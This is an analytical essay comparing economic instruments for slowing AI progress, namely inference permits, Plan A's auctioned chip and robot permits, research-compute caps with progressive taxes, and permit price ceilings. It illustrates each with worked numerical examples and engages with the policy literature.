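Bornstein and Bedi's main reason for giving permits away for free is that companies that had to buy them might move abroad, which they call "AI leakage". They also consider equal shares unfair, because a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to turn many of them away while a small one had permits to spare.

In carbon markets, the leakage argument is plausible but hard to confirm. The European Court of Auditors cites one study that found no leakage from the EU, and others that attribute its absence to the free permits. In Fowlie's model, output-based permits make society worse off if all competitors face the same rules, but the benefits can outweigh the costs if some rivals are exempt. If no rivals are exempt, the loss grows with the square of the share of permit costs refunded, so refunding half causes a quarter of the loss from refunding everything.

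Leakage is probably a greater danger for inference than for cement, because sending a chatbot's answer abroad costs almost nothing. Shipping a tonne of clinker from Alexandria to Rotterdam costs about €20, according to an estimate that Branger and colleagues cite. A government could limit leakage by requiring permits for every answer sold to its residents, wherever the data center is, just as New York's fee covers models that developers deploy in the state.

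The hope that small companies will earn money by selling permits seems less well founded. Companies below the compute threshold are outside the scheme, so they receive no permits to sell. Among those above it, the largest can afford the newest chips and design their own data centers, so they may well be the most efficient and end up being the ones that sell permits.

### Capping inference while exempting training

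Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all compute would be too harsh and damage research. They chose to cap only inference because it brings in most of the revenue of companies such as OpenAI and, according to research they cite, causes a disproportionate share of AI's emissions. For someone who wants to slow frontier training, the drawback is that the cap leaves training out and may encourage more of it.

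Suppose A owns enough chips for 8 units of compute a year and uses 5 to serve customers and 3 for training. If the scheme reduces its inference to 4 units, A has one unit of compute idle. It has already paid for the chips, and training needs no permits, so training could grow by a third. A would also have a reason to train its models for longer so that they need less compute per answer, the reverse of the substitution that a training tax encourages. It could also spend the proceeds from any permits it sells on training. Bornstein and Bedi hope that young companies will invest such income in computing infrastructure.

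Over several years the effect could reverse. Developers train AI models largely to earn money from their use, so a lasting limit on use would make the next training run less profitable. Developers might then buy fewer chips overall. Which effect is stronger depends on how much training investors would finance anyway in the hope of a later breakthrough. The model leaves out training, so it can't be used to compare the two effects.

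Regulators would also find it hard to tell the two activities apart. The cap covers inference for consumers, so a company's use of its own models for research would presumably be exempt. During reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of answers, so the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers. A company could offer a free chatbot, train on the conversations and claim that the whole service was part of training.

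A government that wanted to slow training could apply the tradable permits to training runs instead. It would need to auction the permits or base free ones on training compute in a year that had already ended. If it gave them out in proportion to recent training compute, each large run would earn its developer permits for the next one.

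## Auctioned permits to build AI chips and robots

A cap on AI chip production avoids having to distinguish training from use, because every new chip counts toward the cap however it is used. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes such a cap. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing toward superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans in every way, and they delay it until 2040. The group recommends this policy, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen.

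Under Plan A, countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap their total production of compute and robots. Companies bid for permits to build compute or robots and can trade the permits afterwards. In a podcast summary, Rodriguez and Cox report that the cap is meant to limit growth to one doubling a year. That is a loose limit by today's standards, since an economy growing at 3 percent a year takes more than 23 years to double.

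The US government would pay most of the permit fees to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend". Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* puts the dividend at $45,000 a person in 2032, $1 million in 2035 and $10 million in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a newsletter post whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for a steep fall in prices. Paying $1 million to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $270 trillion, more than twice what the world now produces in a year.

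### A cap on growth and a ceiling on capability

Plan A also limits how capable AI models may become, to address the risk that developers lose control of them. The two governments raise this limit together, then hold it from the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, while AIs at that level help researchers work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

The cap on chips and robots addresses what permitted AI could do in very large numbers. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an America that grows by 150 percent a year and a China that grows by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would have grown nine times as much as the Chinese one, and America could easily crush China. AI-run factories and laboratories could make biological weapons as well as cures, so inspectors from all the participating countries would watch the special zones.

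Neither limit can replace the other. A company with permits for a million chips could use them all for one dangerous training run if there were no ceiling on training compute, and a company that stayed under the ceiling could still run billions of copies of an allowed model if the number of chips weren't limited.

The combination has a weakness. If chip production doubles every year for five years, it rises 32-fold, and most of the new chips sit in data centers that are not allowed to use them to develop more capable AI. The researcher Tom Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder" because a government could quickly switch them to AI research if the agreement collapsed. In *Plan A*, a list of open problems posted a day after the scenario's release, the scenario's first-named author, Larsen (2026), accepts that this is worth exploring. He suggests a version that limits capability mainly by limiting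 compute, which he thinks would also be easier to enforce. The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an AI-driven acceleration of AI research about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relation holds in reverse, a large stock of these chips would make a collapse much more dangerous.

### Selling permits before the chips exist

Only a handful of companies design advanced AI chips, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few manufacture them, including TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC. Astral Codex Ten points out that all these companies are in the United States, China or places that depend closely on one of the two. The governments can order the factories to ship only to approved buyers and can send inspectors to check.

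Under a permit system, a developer without a permit never receives the chips. Under a tax on chips already in use, the developer gets the chips first, and officials must find and value them later. By then, the owner may have moved them abroad or understated what they earn.

The permits need a unit of measurement. A limit on spending would loosen over time, because the price of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. FLOP per second works better for chips, but Larsen concedes that robots have no equivalent measure. Companies would build fewer but larger and faster robots if each one needed a permit, and lighter robots if permits were based on weight. Larsen asks for either a workable measure or another way to limit growth.

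### A cap that doubles every year

In the three-developer example, suppose a unit is now enough chips to perform 10^27 FLOP a year, and costs $1bn a year to own and run. Suppose also that A, B and C already have 3, 2 and 1 units, and the cap lets the total double from 6 to 12. The government auctions six permits, and the developers end up with 6, 4 and 2 units, as they did under the original tradable cap of 12. A permit is therefore again worth $2bn, but now for each year the scarcity lasts. If everyone expects it to last one year, the auction raises $12bn.

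The six older units need no permits, but the cap makes them scarce too. Their owners could rent them out for $3bn a year each instead of $1bn, a total gain of $12bn a year, none of which goes to the government.

In the second year the cap doubles again, to 24 units, and the government has 12 permits to sell. The table shows how the proceeds vary with the increase in each unit's value due to better algorithms, again counting only one year of scarcity.

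| Rise in value per unit | Units wanted without a cap | Permit price | Auction revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18 | $0 | $0 |
| $2bn | 24 | $0 | $0 |
| $3bn | 27 | $1bn | $12bn |
| $4bn | 30 | $2bn | $24bn |
| $6bn | 36 | $4bn | $48bn |

The dividend grows only if demand for compute grows faster than the cap, which keeps doubling. The scenario assumes it will, since world output in its economic model grows about 200-fold during the 2030s even with the limits. If AI turns out to be very useful but doesn't produce growth on that scale, the permits could be worthless by the second auction.

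### A capital tax and a basic income

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares ways to share the gains once machines can do every economically valuable task. In the paper's model, production needs both thinking and physical equipment, and more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. When AI can do all the thinking, companies can copy the software onto as many chips as they have. The supply of chips and robots then limits production, and the share of income going to the owners of physical equipment rises toward 100 percent.

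Growiec and colleagues treat Plan A's permits as a mixture of a tax on this equipment and a basic income that rises with the permit revenue. If the government takes a fraction τ of all income from capital and pays it out equally, their result for the world as a whole simplifies to

variance of incomes after the payments = (1 − τ)² × variance before

where each income is a multiple of the average. With τ at one half, the variance falls to a quarter. Someone who owns 100 times the average amount of capital has 50.5 times the average income instead of 100 times, and someone who owns nothing gets half the average income instead of none.

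The scheme doesn't change who owns the chips and robots. If a later government stopped the dividend, people without capital would again have no income. Growiec and colleagues therefore prefer universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share in the equipment but doesn't let them sell that share. They expect that under a capital tax, the owners would lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their own returns. Epoch AI's *Controlling the Capital After AGI* similarly argues that a basic income depends on the state continuing to support people whose work it no longer needs.

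Building permits only approximate a capital tax. A tax takes a share of what the chips earn each year, while a developer pays for a permit once, before anyone knows what the chips will earn. Suppose the six new units in the example last two years, but bidders pay only $2bn a permit because they expect no scarcity in the second year. If algorithms then raise the value of a unit by $4bn, the owners make another $12bn on those units and owe nothing more, whereas an annual tax would take part of that gain.

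### Hidden chips and home computers

High permit prices also make secret production more profitable. In the first year of the example, an unregistered unit costs $1bn and is worth $3bn. A hidden factory would probably be hard to run because only a handful of suppliers make the equipment it would need, but chips made before the agreement are easier to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of these older chips through sales records and the power use of large data centers. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's calculation that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the untraced chips.

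Plan A would make secret projects somewhat easier in one respect. It requires all AI research to be public, so a secret project would get every improvement in algorithms without doing the research itself. Larsen wants researchers to look for ways to encourage algorithms that work well only at large scale, which would help legal projects but not hidden ones.

Developers could also try to get around the cap by training on phones and home computers. By the plan's estimate, training one frontier model this way would take about 5 to 10 percent of all such devices in the world, and nobody could recruit that many in secret. The largest training run so far to use chips in scattered locations reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips. But the permit price makes poor substitutes more attractive. If a $1bn unit of AI chips needs a $2bn permit, consumer hardware that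 does the same work is cheaper as long as it costs less than $3bn.

If production of consumer chips seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, Plan A would require permits for all of them, redesign them so that they can't train AI, or require permits only for those that hadn't been redesigned. Plan A presents this as a response to an AI-driven boom, but Astral Codex Ten calculates that consumer computing power would double by the mid-2030s at its current growth rate, so the rule might apply even without a boom. Inspectors would also have to make sure that owners couldn't undo the redesign.

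Some critics call the scheme a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies that governments already register and inspect the factories and pharmacies that handle drugs such as Xanax, and that laptop buyers would pay a tax at most and wouldn't need a license. The post also guesses that the chip rules would raise prices by a few percent. That may be right for registration and inspections, but it can't include the permits, which must be expensive to fund the dividend.

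### Dividing the cap between countries

Suppose A and B are in one country and C is in another, so the countries start with 10 and 2 of the 12 units. If each country's compute doubles, they have 20 and 4. If they split the 12 new units equally, they have 16 and 8. Both rules allow 24 units in total, but the first country would prefer doubling and the second would prefer the equal split.

According to Astral Codex Ten, China would accept a deal because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. The capability ceiling would create that tie in model quality, but equal growth rates for compute would preserve America's lead in the number of chips for as long as the agreement lasted.

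Other countries would receive some of the compute, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Benzinga reports that the US government would pay about 4 billion adults outside the United States and China an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. That is a large sum in most countries, but one hundredth of the American dividend.

The scenario bans training practices that a majority of nations considers unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that such an agreement mostly gives strong countries better information about where to apply force. If countries also divided the cap by bargaining power, each would have a reason to build as many chips as possible before the talks. Companies have a similar incentive when free permits depend on their recent compute use.

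Most of the debate about Plan A has been over whether such a deal is possible. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and Plan A asks critics to compare it with other existing plans, not with a pleasant fantasy free of hard choices. A reader of the announcement asked why a government that believed in the danger would leave the AI companies in private hands. If the government took them over, a permit auction would have no private bidders, and the dividend would need another source of money.

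### When the government depends on the revenue

According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, so nearly everyone relies on income from other sources. That would make it politically hard to sell fewer permits, even if officials found a new danger.

The government can sell somewhat fewer permits without losing revenue. In the second year of the example, with a rise in value of $4bn a unit, 12 permits raise $24bn and 9 permits raise $27bn, because the higher price more than makes up for the smaller number. But if the government stops all new building, it sells no permits and raises nothing, so the dividend disappears. The owners of the 12 existing units gain $72bn that year because those units become much scarcer.

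Plan A's pause in the mid-2030s avoids this problem because it stops capability from rising but lets chip building continue. The government could save part of the earlier proceeds in case building has to stop in an emergency. It could also charge an annual fee for every chip in operation, including those from before the agreement, instead of a single payment for permission to build. The dividend would then continue during a pause, and the government would share in any later rise in the chips' value. It would also have to monitor the chips throughout their working lives, which Plan A already proposes for safety reasons.

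## A hard cap on research compute with a rising tax below it

Plan A would limit every new AI chip, whatever its owner did with it. In his 2026 essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, Felipe Calero would limit only research compute, from experiments to final training runs. Companies could use as much compute as they liked to serve customers. Calero isn't sure that slowing AI is, or ever will be, a good idea. He wants governments to have the tools ready in case they find strong evidence of catastrophic risk, or AI begins to speed up its own development faster than society can adapt.

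Under his proposal, each company would have a yearly cap on its research compute. From some level below the cap it would also pay a progressive tax, with a rate that rises as the company approaches the cap, so small companies would pay nothing. A separate cap would limit the size of any single training run. A company could earn a higher yearly cap by winning approval for a safety case, a documented argument that it can manage faster progress safely. Calero gives no figures for any of this, and he wants officials to adjust the limits as evidence comes in. (For mass unemployment he proposes a different tax, on the use of the most capable models.)

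### Why research compute?

Most improvements in algorithms come from experiments inside AI companies, so Calero regards a limit on research compute as the closest thing to a speed brake. A cap on training runs would limit the size of this year's models, but companies could keep finding ways to get more out of each FLOP. He concedes that a training cap would also slow algorithmic progress a little, because some methods work only at scale. For example, models that reason at length would not have worked at the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

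A cap on training runs can miss growth in research compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 for its final training run but probably more for its development as a whole, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5bn in 2024 to about $9bn in 2025. A cap on training runs at GPT-4.5's level would therefore not have affected GPT-5.

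Calero puts final training runs at about a tenth of research compute. The figure comes from an estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Press reports gave $3bn for training compute and $1bn for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years and doubled the $1bn, which brought the total to $5bn. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs at 9.6 percent of that total. Without the doubling, the share would be 12 percent. Using stock market filings, they found 12.3 percent for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent for its rival MiniMax.

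The source supports "about a tenth" for one frontier company in one year, as Calero notes. But it measures dollars, and his cap would count FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that experiments often leave chips idle, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer FLOP than one spent on a final run. If experiments get half as many FLOP per dollar, final runs account for about 18 percent of the FLOP.

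The share of compute spent on final runs determines how much a company could enlarge its biggest model by cutting back on experiments. If A has a cap of 6 units and spends a tenth of it on final runs, its largest model takes at most 0.6 units. Without a cap on single training runs, A could drop its experiments for a year and put nearly all its compute into a model about ten times that size. Calero adds such a cap to prevent this. It would also work sooner than a limit on experiments, which slows progress only over the medium to long term.

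### Caps for sudden harms, taxes for gradual ones

Calero assigns the cap and the tax to different harms. He wants a firm limit to prevent loss of control of an AI system and catastrophic attacks, because each either happens or doesn't. Broader social disruption grows more smoothly with the pace of progress, so he favors a tax there, which lets the most valuable research continue while companies give up the rest. This is close to Weitzman's result that a cap does better than a tax when harm rises steeply. If harm rises gently up to some level of research compute and then rises sharply, the tax can increase with the harm up to that level, and the cap can stop companies from going beyond it.

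Nobody knows where the steep part begins, though, and Calero's yearly cap would only slow the growth of capabilities, which would eventually pass any given level. He replies that slower growth gives testers time to catch a dangerous ability as it emerges. That helps only if the tests are good and officials can tighten the cap quickly. He accepts that a complete pause might be right if harm arrives abruptly with no reliable warning signs.

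### The three developers under a company cap

Suppose the units in the three-developer example are research compute, with a cap of 6 units per company and a tax of $1bn on each unit above 4. A would buy 7 units at the taxed price, but the cap limits it to 6. B buys 5, and C buys 4, as it would without the policy. The total is 15 units, and the tax raises $3bn. The last column of the table shows what happens if better algorithms then raise the value of every unit by $3bn.

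| Policy | A | B | C | Total units | Revenue | After the rise in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 6 each, no tax | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 | $0 | 6, 6 and 6 (total 18) |
| Cap of 6 each, $1bn tax on units from 4 to 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 | $3bn | 6, 6 and 6 (total 18) |
| Cap of 6 each, tax rate rising from $0 at 4 units to $4bn at 6 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4 | 14 | $2.2bn | 6, 5.7 and 5 (total 16.7) |
| 15 auctioned permits, no company cap | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 | $15bn | 7, 5 and 3 (total 15) |

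The $1bn tax adds little to the cap. It makes B give up one unit, but A pays $2bn and uses as much compute as it would have anyway. After the rise in value, the tax changes nobody's behavior. The steeper tax in the third row does more, because it slows every developer before it reaches the cap and still holds B and C back after the rise. Calero's progressive rate is therefore an important part of the design, and legislators who replaced it with a low flat rate would mostly be raising money.

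### Followers catch up

After the rise in value, A, B and C all use 6 units, although A would have used 11 without the policy and C only 7. A company cap constrains the leaders first, and Calero admits that it would let more followers catch up, which makes some risks worse. A leader that is far ahead can delay a model for more testing and still stay ahead. In the race model by Jensen and colleagues, a closer contest leads developers to cut corners on safety.

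The gaps between leading developers are already small enough for this to matter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and SpaceXAI, in fifth place, about 0.6 million. If all five devote the same share to research, a cap set at SpaceXAI's current research level would cut OpenAI's research compute by almost two-thirds and leave all five equal. The estimates are rough, and the ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap.

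Followers can also copy the leaders' ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Under a company cap, that disadvantage would shrink or vanish, and followers would still copy the leaders.

Total research compute isn't fixed either, because every new company gets its own cap. Three more developers the size of A would bring the industry to 36 units. Calero suggests that a government might also need a field-wide cap, since published research and copied ideas would otherwise keep algorithms improving. The compute under that cap would have to be divided among developers, and economists would usually use tradable permits to do it.

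### Unequal harm and tradable permits

Calero finds cap-and-trade less attractive for AI than for carbon. A ton of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it, but a FLOP spent on frontier research is not interchangeable with a FLOP used by a startup. A permit market moves compute to whoever pays the most, regardless of this difference.

The last row of the table shows the result of issuing fifteen tradable permits. The initial total is the same as under Calero's cap and tax, but C ends up with one unit fewer and A with one more, which reduces the cost of restraint from $2.5bn to $1.5bn. If the seventh unit at the leading company is much more dangerous than the fourth at a follower, the saving isn't worth it. But the permits also hold the total at 15 after the rise in value and prevent C from catching up with A.

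The objection about unequal harm applies to taxes too. Calero praises taxes for letting the most valuable work continue, except when the companies willing to pay most also create the most risk. His progressive rate helps by charging large companies more. A regulator could get a similar effect with permits by weighting them for risk or limiting how many one company may use. So unequal harm is a good argument against plain cap-and-trade, but not against every version of it.

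### The backlog of progress under a cap

While a cap holds AI research back, chips keep getting cheaper and algorithms keep improving. Calero uses the term "overhang" for the gap between what companies are allowed to do and what they could do. If the government lifts the cap, companies can close that gap all at once.

Suppose officials freeze the size of training runs for two years. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months and the price of compute falls by 30 percent a year, the budget that bought a run at the limit when the freeze began would buy one with about 13 times the effective compute when it ends. If limits on research compute had halved the pace of algorithmic progress, the increase would be about fivefold. This is a further reason to limit research compute as well as training, though cheaper chips would still contribute to the increase.

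Calero uses the overhang to argue against short pauses, such as the six months that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for after the release of GPT-4. He thinks extra time is most valuable in what he calls a critical window, when AI is close enough to a dangerous ability for researchers to study that ability but does not yet have it. A pause that ends before this window does not lengthen it, and may shorten it if the backlog speeds up progress just as the window opens. He therefore wants a slowdown that starts before the window and lasts through it, with a cap that keeps rising slowly. A longer window also gives thieves more time to steal a nearly dangerous model.

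A larger backlog also makes a cap harder to enforce, because more countries and companies can afford to exceed it and each has more to gain by doing so. In the example, one more unit of compute at the cap would earn A about $1.5bn before the rise in value and about $4.5bn after it, net of the cost of the compute. The tax relieves some of this pressure below the cap, since companies will pay it to do more research as research becomes more valuable. For the same reason, the tax slows them less each year.

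The eventual size of the backlog is uncertain. Calero points out that years of lower demand would slow chip development. Progress might also level off naturally before the limits end, leaving little to release.

### A higher cap for a safety case

An approved safety case is worth more when the cap binds more tightly. Suppose approval raises a company's cap from 6 units to 8 and the $1bn tax applies to the extra units. At first A would use only one of them and gain $0.5bn, but after the rise in value it would use both and gain $6bn. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive to invest in safety when the backlog is large.

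Approval could also restore a careful developer's lead. If only A gets approval, the three companies use 8, 6 and 6 units. But if all three get it, the total rises from 18 to 22, so lenient approvals would loosen the cap just as lenient risk weights do.

Safety experiments also use research compute, so a company near its cap has a reason to cut them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would let developers leave out of their compute totals any work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as tests for national security dangers. Developers would have to justify this to auditors in detail, because much safety research also makes models more capable.

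### Regulating companies instead of models

Calero's yearly cap applies to a company, not to a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make a more general case for regulating companies rather than models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which spends extra compute on reasoning before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold but outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Some risks also don't come from a single model. A company might fail to protect a dangerous algorithm from thieves, or run dozens of small models that together can do what none can do alone.

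As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spent more than $1bn on general-purpose AI research in the previous year or plans to in the current one. Unlike New York's revenue test, this would include a new company that has billions from investors but no product. They don't say what covered companies should have to do, but they mention options ranging from disclosure to inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants.

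In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado would keep the law focused on models. She agrees that fixed compute thresholds are a poor guide to risk, but wants Congress to have CAISI develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a definition would discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities in their own models. That is a serious problem while regulators depend on developers for most of their information. A capability test also can't control the pace of research, because it doesn't measure how much research a company does.

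Calero's tax needs more exact figures than Ball and Ramakrishnan's test. A company estimated to spend about $3bn a year passes their test even if it actually spends $2.8bn. But under a tax of $1bn a unit, a counting error of 0.2 units changes the bill by $200m.

Spending is easier to audit than FLOP, but Calero prefers to count FLOP because he thinks spending is easier to manipulate and a limit on it would affect companies unevenly. A spending limit also loosens as compute gets cheaper, so companies well below the $1bn threshold could eventually build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this problem and say they have no very good answer.

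### Splitting companies

A company can't avoid a company-wide cap by splitting a training run, since all its runs count together, but it can by splitting itself into smaller firms. If A divides into two firms with 4 units each, and B into two with 3 each, no firm reaches the cap or pays any tax, and total compute returns to 18 units.

Calero says the law would have to add up the compute of related firms. State laws already do this for revenue. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), like New York's act, treats companies under common control as affiliates, and its revenue test combines their revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that banking and labor law have similar tests. They expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

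A common-control rule doesn't cover independent companies that cooperate. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as a single developer. They would exempt freely available models made by others, but would consider counting any that the developer had released in the previous six months or so. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and avoid counting the compute used to train it. Two companies with no contract between them could still take turns building on each other's public models.

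### Booking research as inference

A company can also record research as customer service, without changing its structure. Once A is at the cap after the rise in value, a whole extra unit of research hidden this way is worth about $4.5bn to it. Calero suggests subtracting a company's inference compute from its total and comparing the result with the research compute it reports, but this check fails if the inference figure is false. The cap on training runs offers some protection, because a large run is harder to pass off as customer service than thousands of small experiments.

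Outsiders can verify little from Anthropic's IPO filing about how much of its compute goes to research. The company runs all its compute as a single shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9bn of the company's $8.9bn compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

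Comparing serving costs with revenue wouldn't reliably show whether a company had recorded research as customer service. Serving customers cost Anthropic 88 cents of each dollar it earned in the first half of 2025 and 15 cents a year later. If a company in that position recorded a tenth of its research spending as customer service, the 15 cents would rise to 18, which an auditor could easily mistake for an ordinary change in costs. Records of how many tokens customers bought would be a better check, although free use would remain hard to verify.

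### Disputed categories

Some compute is hard to classify even for an honest company. Developers use existing models to write synthetic data for training new ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that generating this data will take about 20 percent of a leading company's compute. If synthetic data generation made up a quarter of A's research compute and the law left it out, A could use 8 units and report 6, and the original cap would have no effect on A.

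A narrow count can be misleading. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. According to Casper and colleagues, that figure left out the cost of training a more powerful DeepSeek model, from which V3 learned much of what it could do. They want companies to count such teacher models and discarded versions, and to file itemized reports that auditors can check.

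Calero would count any compute that a company controls or pays for if the output benefits its research in some way. This clearly includes generating synthetic data, and it could include much of a chatbot's ordinary traffic, since developers learn from their users' conversations. Ball and Ramakrishnan foresee a harder case, in which models keep learning after release and every customer request also trains them slightly. A broad rule would then make the research cap apply to all AI use, while a narrow one would let a company do much of its training on customer requests without counting it.

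## Price ceilings on permits

A safety valve would let a company at Calero's hard cap buy more research compute, which it otherwise can't do at any price. The regulator issues a fixed number of tradable permits and promises to sell extra ones to anyone who wants them, at a ceiling price it announces in advance. While permits trade below that price, nobody buys the extra permits and the cap holds. If demand pushes the market price up to the ceiling, developers buy from the regulator instead of paying each other more, and the scheme then works like a tax at the ceiling price.

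Price ceilings on permits come from pollution policy. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed a market in pollution permits (which they called licenses) with a fixed charge for each unit a company emitted beyond its permits. The charge capped the permit price, and a smaller fixed sum paid to companies for each unused permit put a floor under it. When cleaning up costs more than expected, this combination brings emissions closer to the best level than a tax or a cap alone.

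Nobody appears to have proposed a safety valve for training compute. Christoph doesn't mention a ceiling, a floor or a reserve. *AI Cap-and-Trade* comes closest, perhaps unintentionally, because companies that exceed their permits would pay a heavy penalty. Jacoby and Ellerman (2002), in *The Safety Valve and Climate Policy*, point out that a fixed penalty per unit works like a price ceiling, since no company will pay more for a permit than the penalty. The American acid rain program charged $2,000 for each ton of sulfur dioxide without a permit, far more than anyone expected a permit to cost. Denmark's penalty for power companies was only about $5 per ton of carbon dioxide, so low that they were likely to pay it often. Jacoby and Ellerman regard the Danish scheme as essentially a tax with tradable exemptions.

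### The three developers with a ceiling

Suppose the regulator issues 12 tradable permits to the three developers and sets a price ceiling of $3bn per permit. At first permits trade at $2bn, so the ceiling has no effect. Then better algorithms add $3bn to the value of every unit. Under a pure cap the permit price would rise to $5bn, but the ceiling holds it at $3bn. At that price A, B and C use 8, 6 and 4 units, and the regulator sells them six extra permits for a total of $18bn.

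The regulator could also limit how many extra permits it sells. With a reserve of three, the developers buy all three and compute stops at 15 units, but the price rises past the ceiling to $4bn. The regulator should auction these permits, because anyone who bought one for $3bn could resell it for $4bn.

| Policy after the rise in value | A | B | C | Total units | Permit or tax price | Cost of restraint | Loss if harm is flat | Loss if harm rises steeply |
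|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | $5bn | $37.5bn | $13.5bn | $3.4bn |
| Cap of 12, reserve of 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 | $4bn | $24bn | $6bn | $0.4bn |
| Cap of 12, ceiling of $3bn | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 | $3bn | $13.5bn | $1.5bn | $9.4bn |
| Tax of $2bn a unit | 9 | 7 | 5 | 21 | $2bn | $6bn | $0 | $30.4bn |

The last two columns show each policy's loss compared with the ideal amount of compute, under the same two assumptions about harm as before. Either every unit does $2bn of harm, or an extra unit does $2bn of harm at 12 units and the figure rises by $1bn with each further unit. The ceiling and the reserve avoid the worst results of both the cap and the tax.

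A ceiling with several price steps can work better than a single price. In the steep case, the regulator could offer one extra permit at $3bn, a second at $4bn and a third at $5bn. The developers would buy the first two, bringing the total to 14 units, and the loss would be less than $0.1bn. But the regulator can only choose these prices well if it knows how quickly harm rises.

A price floor addresses the opposite problem, a fall in value that would make permits worthless. If each unit were worth $3bn less than at the start, developers facing a floor of $1bn would use six units and leave six permits unsold. Jacoby and Ellerman note that safety valve proposals for carbon had left out the floor, although concern about getting the price right logically applies to prices that are too low as well as too high.

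### Estimates of the gain for carbon

The best-known estimate comes from Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, a working paper that preceded his journal article *Combining price and quantity controls to mitigate global climate change* (2002). He simulated climate policy under thousands of combinations of assumptions about growth, costs and damage. On average, the best cap was worth $69bn to the world and the best tax $337bn. The best cap with a price ceiling was worth nearly five times as much as the cap alone, but only about $2bn more than the tax. The best ceiling was close to the best tax rate, and the number of permits issued made little difference.

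Price ceilings mattered most when the cap was too tight. In Pizer's model, holding emissions at their 1990 level regardless of cost loses the world about $3.4 trillion on average. A ceiling of $50 per ton of carbon turns that loss into a gain of $146 billion. A ceiling of $100 cuts the loss to $287 billion, less than a tenth of the original, even though there is only about a one-in-four chance that anyone would need to buy permits at that price in 2010. Most of the original loss comes from a minority of cases in which growth is high and cutting emissions is very expensive.

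Pizer also thinks a pure cap encourages companies to exaggerate their costs. If they look desperate enough, the government may relax the cap, so they might postpone research or keep old plants open. AI developers could similarly exaggerate the medical discoveries that a compute cap is preventing. With a price ceiling, they know what an extra permit will cost, whatever they claim.

These numbers depend on one year's emissions adding little to the carbon dioxide already in the air, and compute probably doesn't work this way. Stopping all emissions in 1995 would have reduced the stock that humans had added by only about 6 percent, so an extra ton that year did nearly the same harm whether emissions were high or low. Compute accumulates much faster. If the industry doubled its use every year, the latest year would account for about half of all the compute it had ever used. A single training run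 might also produce a dangerous ability that no earlier model had.

### When harm arrives suddenly

A price ceiling lets total compute exceed the cap when compute is most valuable, which may also be when it is most dangerous. In the earlier case where the new algorithms raise harm as much as value, the ideal total is still 12 units, so the ceiling allows six too many. The regulator can't tell from a permit price of $3bn whether developers have found a way to sell more advertising or to automate hacking. If using more than 16 units would cause a disaster, the pure cap and the limited reserve prevent it, but the ceiling doesn't.

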